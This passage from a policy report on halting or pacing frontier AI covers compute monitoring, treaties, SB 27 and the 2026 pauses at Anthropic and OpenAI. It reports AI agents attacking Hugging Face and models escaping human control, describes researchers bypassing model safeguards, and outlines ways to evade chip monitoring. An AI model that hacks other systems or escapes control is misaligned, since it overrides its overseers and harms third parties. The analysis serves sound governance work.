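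A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work on each question for longer, and this extra computation doesn't count as training. The leading open models would fit on an undeclared group of chips, since they take up about 1,000 gigabytes and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Peter Barnett notes that if dangerous abilities required very large amounts of extra computation, only large sites could supply it, and inspectors would already be there. But the inspectors would have to check what people were using models for, which is harder and more intrusive than checking whether chips are training.

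The third method is to spread a training run over many small sites. A hundred groups of 16 H100s, costing about $50 million in total, could perform 10²⁴ operations in a week if they lost no time exchanging data. The treaty forbids this, but inspectors would have to detect it. Slow connections used to make this method impractical, but according to Al Ramiah and colleagues, Google DeepMind researchers have shown that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the connection speed it once needed. This also weakens the plan to use slow cables to prevent training.

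Governments could respond by lowering the number of chips that people may keep without declaring them, limiting the chips' memory, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each measure would affect more people who are doing nothing dangerous, and a skilled developer might disguise the traffic.

### How governments could lose the option

Peter Barnett describes four broad ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI: they lose track of the chips, limits on training stop working, someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or a halt becomes politically impossible. Some of these would be much harder to undo than others.

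| Could governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods or entirely new ones; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of AI that can spread and run without human help |
| Difficult | Chips that nobody can track; training across many sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a conflict between the United States and China |
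| Possible | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; countries' refusal to accept inspections or punish violations |

Peter Barnett gives no date by which governments must act, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to tell when a model can speed up AI research dangerously on its own. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, so governments can still track it. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly.

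The automation of AI research may be the nearest deadline. If models could do the research, restricting a few thousand human experts would achieve much less. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies often miss their targets, but if OpenAI met this one, it would probably do so before the more secure chips were ready.

An unknown deadline is a convenient argument for someone who already favours a halt, since it can justify acting at any time. But Peter Barnett's immediate proposals would be worthwhile even if the deadline were far away, and none of them would stop a training run. Governments would track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. They would also exchange information with China and make companies report their models' abilities.

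### When would the limit be lifted?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None set out conditions for its members to agree that its purpose had been met and end it. They mostly covered what would happen if a country wanted to leave early.

An AI treaty needs such conditions because its members would still want the benefits of advanced AI. Ideally, a condition would show whether development had become safe and would also be easy to check. Finke found none that did both well:

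| Condition for raising the limit | How well it tracks the danger | How easy it is to check |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents have occurred | Medium | High |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High |
| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced far enough | High | Medium |

Someone who wanted the limit to stay could cause an incident on purpose, and years without incidents involving weaker models would be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe. Safety tests can also mislead. In one study that Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours on a system, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

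Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the member countries couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave early with four months' notice, because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is four months and the other members would need time to react if a country outside the agreement began building one.

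If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a ceiling fixed for five years would restrict much less by the end. Methods would then be 243 times as efficient, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve about half as much as Grok 4's training run did with 2025 methods. Finke acknowledges that a limit on computation alone would not pause AI development.

The MIRI treaty has no end date. Its drafters suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems and experts agree that their methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored AI project. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

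These designs differ partly in what happens when countries disagree. Under Finke's plan, a country that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to end. Under MIRI's, either the United States or China could keep the ceiling in place forever by refusing to raise it. Someone who thinks the danger is extreme should prefer MIRI's rule, but a government that expects large benefits from AI would be more likely to sign Finke's.

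### A ban in US law

A country could also try to halt development through its own laws. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

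*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, counts a system as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. People who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

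The ban would also cover systems with certain dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would prohibit.

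The objection is strong. Most researchers use "AGI" to mean a system that only matches people, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill. The sponsors justify a ban by citing recent cases in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped human control and hacked other companies. If those abilities are grounds for a ban, the law could require companies to withdraw or alter models that people already use, which is a much harsher demand than a halt to training. Supporters might welcome that, but they would have to defend withdrawing existing models as well as halting training.

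The definitions also create a problem for developers who want to obey the law, because they might learn that a system is illegal only after training it. With a FLOP limit, they would know before training. Congress could avoid some of this uncertainty by using a FLOP limit for the temporary pause and keeping the ability-based definitions for the permanent ban, but the sponsors' summary does not specify a FLOP limit.

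A US law would not bind developers in other countries, so the bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that UK legislators are pursuing their own ban and that the campaign group ControlAI says it is working on similar bans in other countries. MIRI's team estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

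## Would slowing development work where halting it would not?

A treaty or a national ban would require companies to give up the next model altogether. In 2026, many people in the industry asked only that companies develop new models more slowly. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that stopping and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. Pacing, as the slower approach is called, would let governments speed AI up when they are comfortable with its security and slow it down when they are not. But Leicht complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack policies that nobody wants and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

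By December, there were two main proposals. One would limit the share of computing power that a company may use for research, and the other would make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

### The employees' letter

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" now has 1,386 signatories. They include Amodei, Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, although Zuckerberg has opposed a coordinated slowdown.

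The signatories warn that AI companies could be close to automating their own research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but the tools for doing so don't exist yet. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to stop training now, and they propose no speed limit or date.

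Their personal comments show how much the letter leaves open. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" that nobody will leave unilaterally. Sutskever thinks pacing can work only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. All three signed a request for tools, but that is weak evidence that they would accept the same limit.

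### Amodei's two essays

Amodei gave two reasons in September for wanting to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents could do together. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
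2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The steps can happen in any order, and none of them halts training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed them in November with five principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve AI, and pace frontier development more generally. Under the testing rules, the government could block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

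The most specific proposal is the speed limit, which would require a company that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could make much longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying a federal law should not protect companies from liability.

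Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The first of these reasons also counts against slowing down. Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, supports this by noting that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, computing power will increasingly replace researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn from American models.

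But if the American advantage is large enough to allow a year of slower progress, it should also allow a short pause. Amodei's case against any pause therefore depends more on his belief that companies can make AI safe while they continue to develop it. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

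### How much time would a wait buy?

If a company had to wait 60 days for each new model, its researchers would continue their work with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. But each new model would still arrive a little late, which would delay its use in developing the next one. These delays would add up over several generations.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days in total. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Even then, the delay is well short of the "extra year or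 two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

A brief halt to large training runs might gain even less time. Lifland estimates that delaying one pre-training run by six weeks, as Anthropic has said it will do, would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. All these numbers come from one group's model of how AI speeds up research, and they are very uncertain.

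A wait also needs a clear starting point, because developers save many versions of a model during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version it wants to use. Until the wait was over, the developer could use that version only for safety tests and further training. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, such as an attack by another AI, the auditor could let the developer use one version early.

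### What California's SB 27 would require

California may be the first place to make such rules law. On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with the support of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe how it would work. (They have advised one of the bill's sponsors.)

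The main limits would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, half the estimate for GPT-4, and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. That figure includes pay as well as computing. From 1 April 2027, these developers would face two restrictions:

- **A cap on research.** Only a certain percentage of a developer's computing power could go to frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research.
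- **A lag before internal use.** For a certain period after the last change to a model's weights, the developer could train it, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to make a material improvement to how it builds frontier models.

The bill does not yet give the percentage or the length of the lag, so nobody can say how strict it would be.

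Developers would also have to publish regular reports on their models' abilities, how they divide their computing power, and how much their employees think AI speeds up their work. From July 2027, California's emergency services office could limit progress in other ways or set a minimum share of computing power for safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

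Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A court could order a developer to comply and, for each violation, fine it daily up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide annual revenue, also left blank, whichever is greater. OpenAI took in about $110 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it could easily afford $1 million a day. But a fine of even 1% of $40 billion in annual revenue would be $400 million a day, which no company could ignore for long.

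### The exemption for smaller models

Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". They worry most that both limits leave out models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could train a new model just below that level and use it for research immediately. Trained with current methods, it might well be better than the older, larger model that the lag would otherwise force the company to use.

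This seems realistic, since DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B were all below the threshold. Matching Grok 4 with 10²⁵ FLOP would require methods 50 times as efficient as those of 2025. That would take one to three and a half years at the estimated rates of improvement, which range from threefold to 60-fold a year.

The exemption could also let companies escape the cap. The $1 billion test counts only spending on models above the threshold, so a developer that moved enough of its research to smaller models might no longer be covered. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Legislators would then need another way to exempt the many harmless small models, perhaps by testing what a model can do.

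Another gap is that start-ups could immediately use a large developer's newest model for AI research, and their discoveries could reach the developer.

### Easier to keep, or merely weaker?

SB 27 would leave companies free to sell the models they have, and even to sell a new model while their own researchers waited to use it. The cap would also free computing power for customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of what might happen:

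| Use of a company's computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company could serve about 2.7 times as many requests with the same chips. If it found enough customers, it would earn more while spending less on research. Prices would probably fall if every company did this at once, but AI companies have promised their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and a cap would still let them earn money from the chips. They could also keep releasing better models, so investors would have less to lose than under a halt.

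Companies would also be less tempted to break a cap than a halt. A company that secretly broke a halt could have a new model that nobody else was allowed to build, while one that broke a cap would only get its next model sooner. That could still be worth a great deal when rivals are a few months apart, so a cap would need enforcement.

A slowdown would be harder to check than a halt. Inspectors can look for a training run on 100,000 chips, but to enforce a cap on work that makes models more capable, they would have to know what each job was for. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job, use AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs make models more capable, and publish the totals for an auditor to verify. Work that improves both safety and capability would count towards the cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues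 that a waiting period needs the same reports, because a company could otherwise use a forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

SB 27's provisions for verification are weak. Independent checks of developers' reports would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and each developer could choose its own method of counting operations. Companies would therefore have less reason to cheat than under a halt, but more opportunity to do so.

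A cap on the share of computing power used for AI research also restricts companies less as they buy more chips. If a company cut research from 64% of its computing power to 15%, and its total computing power tripled each year, after 16 months it would be doing as much research as before the cap, though still far less than it could have done without one. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) recommends combining a cap with a deployment lag, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag matters more once AI does most of the research.

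The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed that companies release a model publicly before using it for their own AI research. This would give them a commercial reason to comply and let the public see what models they had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that the incentives would be too perverse. A company in a hurry to use a dangerous model for research would have a reason to release it publicly first. SB 27's lag avoids this problem because an early release would not shorten it.

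### Stopping when a model fails a test

Caps and lags apply whether or not a model is dangerous. A conditional pause would start only when tests found a problem. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a version for all frontier developers:

1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
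2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and also stop work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Everyone resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

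If one model's failure required every company to stop, a company that reported a problem would not lose its place to rivals, as it could if each company had promised to stop only when its own model failed. But all the companies would want tests that models could pass, and a company might avoid testing for anything that could halt the whole industry. Outside testers would help with both problems.

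Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to set up the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model failed the auditor's tests, or be legally required to pause. An agreement between competitors might break antitrust law. A shared auditor could reduce that risk by notifying companies itself, and a legal requirement would reduce it further.

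They do not say how dangerous a model must be to fail, or how similar another model must be before its developer has to stop. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, companies could have argued for months about whether their models were similar to OpenAI's. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models but thinks such disputes are unavoidable, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. That is a good reason to start with a cap or a lag, neither of which requires showing each time that a model is dangerous.

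### Can one number set the pace?

Companies could avoid some of those arguments if they agreed on a measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training. If a model gives the correct next word fragment a probability p, its loss on that fragment is −ln p. Perplexity is

e^(average loss)

A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

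Pachocki wants developers to set common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and to cross each one only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He published OpenAI's results in November, although they could help competitors. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but says a limit based on it would have drawbacks that other rules would need to address.

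The main drawback of a limit on perplexity is that perplexity leaves out post-training, which accounted for much of GPT-5's improvement. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good base models, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less, because companies would put more money into post-training.

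Companies could also game the perplexity measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear weaker than it was. They would accept a perplexity limit as part of a set of rules, but they prefer other ways of pacing development.

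### Who would write the rules, and who would check them?

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation to serve itself. Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

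Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, replies that the serious restrictions in California's bills fall only on frontier companies, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. This is a good answer for small start-ups, which SB 27 would not restrict, but a weaker one for large companies that are trying to catch up. Under a 15% cap, a leader with 100 units of computing power could use 15 for research, while a challenger with 30 could use only 4.5. If the challenger had few customers, many of its chips might sit idle unless it rented them out. A waiting period is fairer, because the company whose new model is furthest ahead of its old one loses the most.

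Karpf objects that AI companies should not police themselves at all. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit those supervisors because the government makes them. He also argues that an evaluator earning a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk would eventually apply for a job there. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

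In the essay Karpf was answering, Amodei had already called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. Without such a requirement, a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can remove them. A law would answer part of Karpf's objection, but someone independent would still have to pay the evaluators well and protect them from dismissal.

### Too little, too late?

Advocates of a halt worry that pacing will not gain enough time. Larsen and Dean, who propose pacing, concede that a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to negotiate something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

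Even that year may come too late. One member of the AI Futures Project thinks there is an even chance that AI will match the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after SB 27's limits would begin, and his co-authors expect it later that year. California's legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), which leaves less than three months to pass the bill before its limits would begin. Congress might also override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal law would block state rules on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

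Some California lawmakers would go further and impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, through a package introduced on the same day as SB 27 (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

Supporters of a halt can also support a slowdown. Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide halt, was heartened by SB 27 and a companion bill on safety standards. SB 27 would also give California much of what it would need to enforce stricter limits. Once companies had to account for their computing power, officials with the legal authority could lower the cap on research each year, or cut it almost to zero if a model frightened them.

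## Have halts held before?

If the next model is worth too much to give up, an AI company can be expected to keep working on it as long as its rivals do. Events in 2026 tested that prediction. Anthropic kept a powerful model off the market, the US government took another Anthropic model away from customers, OpenAI interrupted training, and Anthropic then postponed a training run. Each stop was shorter and narrower than the one campaigners want. The record for other technologies is longer and includes a moratorium that collapsed in less than three years and a ban on a group of chemicals that has lasted for decades.

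### Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos Preview off the market

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had trained its most capable model so far, Claude Mythos Preview, and did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic feared that attackers would soon have similar abilities and use them before the flaws were fixed. It therefore gave access only to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

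Anthropic later proposed loosening the restriction by adding about 70 organisations, but the White House objected, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026).

Anthropic could easily afford the restriction. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, together less than 1% of its $11.6 billion revenue for the quarter. It also gave up whatever the public would have paid for the model, but it still made its first operating profit that quarter. Partners who used up the free credit could keep using the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so the restricted model could still bring in money.

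Anthropic always meant to sell models this capable once it had better safeguards. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. It restricted Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. Anthropic had postponed sales but continued to develop new models.

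### The US government takes Fable 5 away

Customers had access to Fable 5 for three days. On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos from foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom a ban on sales would not normally affect. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) says that the pause safety experts had long called for "may finally have happened", but that it had come from the White House.

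The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more requests that were harmless. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers got the model back the next day.

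Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, so OpenAI could not freely sell its newest model either. Customers bore much of the burden. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a critic warning that a blunt restriction can "hurt defenders, slow patching, fracture teams".

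The US government had one of the country's best models withdrawn within hours, although American officials often say that the United States cannot pause because China would not. Anthropic complied even though it thought the evidence was weak. But the government stopped the use of a finished model rather than development, and it relented within three weeks, so the episode is much better evidence that it can impose a halt than that it would maintain one.

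### OpenAI interrupts its training

OpenAI stopped some of its development work as well. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company shut down a service that its training relied on. It also paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It soon restored a more limited version of the service, then reviewed the paused work one job at a time.

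OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and developers reward good results. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes the pause as covering "some aspects" of training. Axios reported that Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause.

On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model not involved in the July attack, might have hacking abilities that the company classes as "critical". It restricted work on Astra to more secure computers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks before.

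The two-week pause had ended by 18 August, but OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. Researchers were using smaller runs to check how the models behaved, and the company gave no start date for the large one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security work "incurred great cost and delays", without giving a total. It estimates that ongoing monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a company using 100 chips to run its agents would need about another 20 to monitor them.

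The restriction on Astra mostly moved computing power to other models. OpenAI later found that in the week after 7 August, its allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in the runs OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A halt that covers only the most dangerous model could have the same effect unless it also limits how a company may use the spare chips.

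The measurement does not cover the effect of the first two weeks, when computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Much of the Astra work that continued before 7 August was also meant to test the new safeguards. OpenAI therefore did more than rearrange its work, but it never stopped all its research.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing that it had paused some of its training. Two days earlier, OpenAI had concluded that the model did have critical hacking abilities and needed stronger safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Semafor reported that only businesses could use Astra at first, so that they had time to fix their own systems. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, Axios noted.

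Anthropic did not join the pause. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So OpenAI stopped some of its training while its closest rival carried on. OpenAI's revenue still rose by almost half that quarter, though nobody knows how much more it would have earned without the delays.

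OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had just broken into another company's systems, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and trouble with investors before its expected stock-market listing. An accident can make stopping profitable for a while, which is one reason a company might pause in July and then release its largest model in September.

### Anthropic delays its next model

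Anthropic acted without having an accident first. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced several steps that Parekh lists:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work may continue.
- Pre-training of the next model will begin in January at the earliest instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks.
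- General releases of new frontier models will stop until Anthropic has better classifiers for detecting misuse.
- More than 100 further technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, including some of the most senior people working on capabilities. Dozens had already moved.

Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to repeat them. The 14-day wait is also shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

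The six-week delay is meant to give Anthropic time to secure the new model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and calls it "very substantial" in a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The halt on general releases has no stated end date, but it is less demanding than it sounds because it covers only new models, and Anthropic can keep selling its existing ones (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

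Outsiders cannot tell how much the delay will set Anthropic back. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pre-training and would have spent the next few weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be risky after such a public announcement, because an employee would probably expose it. That risk gives some protection against an outright lie, but less against a delay that employees see as real but that happens to fit the company's schedule.

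The transfer of staff is more convincing. Chips waiting for a training run can do other work, as they did at OpenAI, but a researcher who moves to security stops improving the next model. If Anthropic keeps the transferred staff in their new jobs after January, the move could slow its capability research for longer than the six-week delay.

Anthropic had also faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally, according to Nolan. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, left in September, saying of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." A company that hires people by promising to be careful can lose them by racing, so not all of its commercial interests favour faster training. Investors did not punish the announcement either.

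### What happened to the promises to pause

Anthropic once had a stronger commitment to stop. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of ability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if those safeguards were not ready in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

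The promise always included an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

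Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who had written in 2023 that the world would pause if everyone shared his views, led the revision. In the new policy, Anthropic makes the incentive argument that if one company paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research.

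Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons. The levels of ability were hard to recognise. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that better models were available by the end. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and a company alone could not achieve the strongest security that a future model might need. Williams and Freund add that the old rules discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the admission could have forced the company to stop.

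Under version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | When the promise ends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained | When Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
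| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they are safe | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good | When it matches them |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to delay if it is far enough ahead to wait or if its rivals have already taken strong precautions. These are the situations in which stopping would put Anthropic at the least disadvantage. If several companies were level and one was careless, Anthropic would have no obligation to delay, though an extra reckless competitor would be most dangerous then. The policy adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

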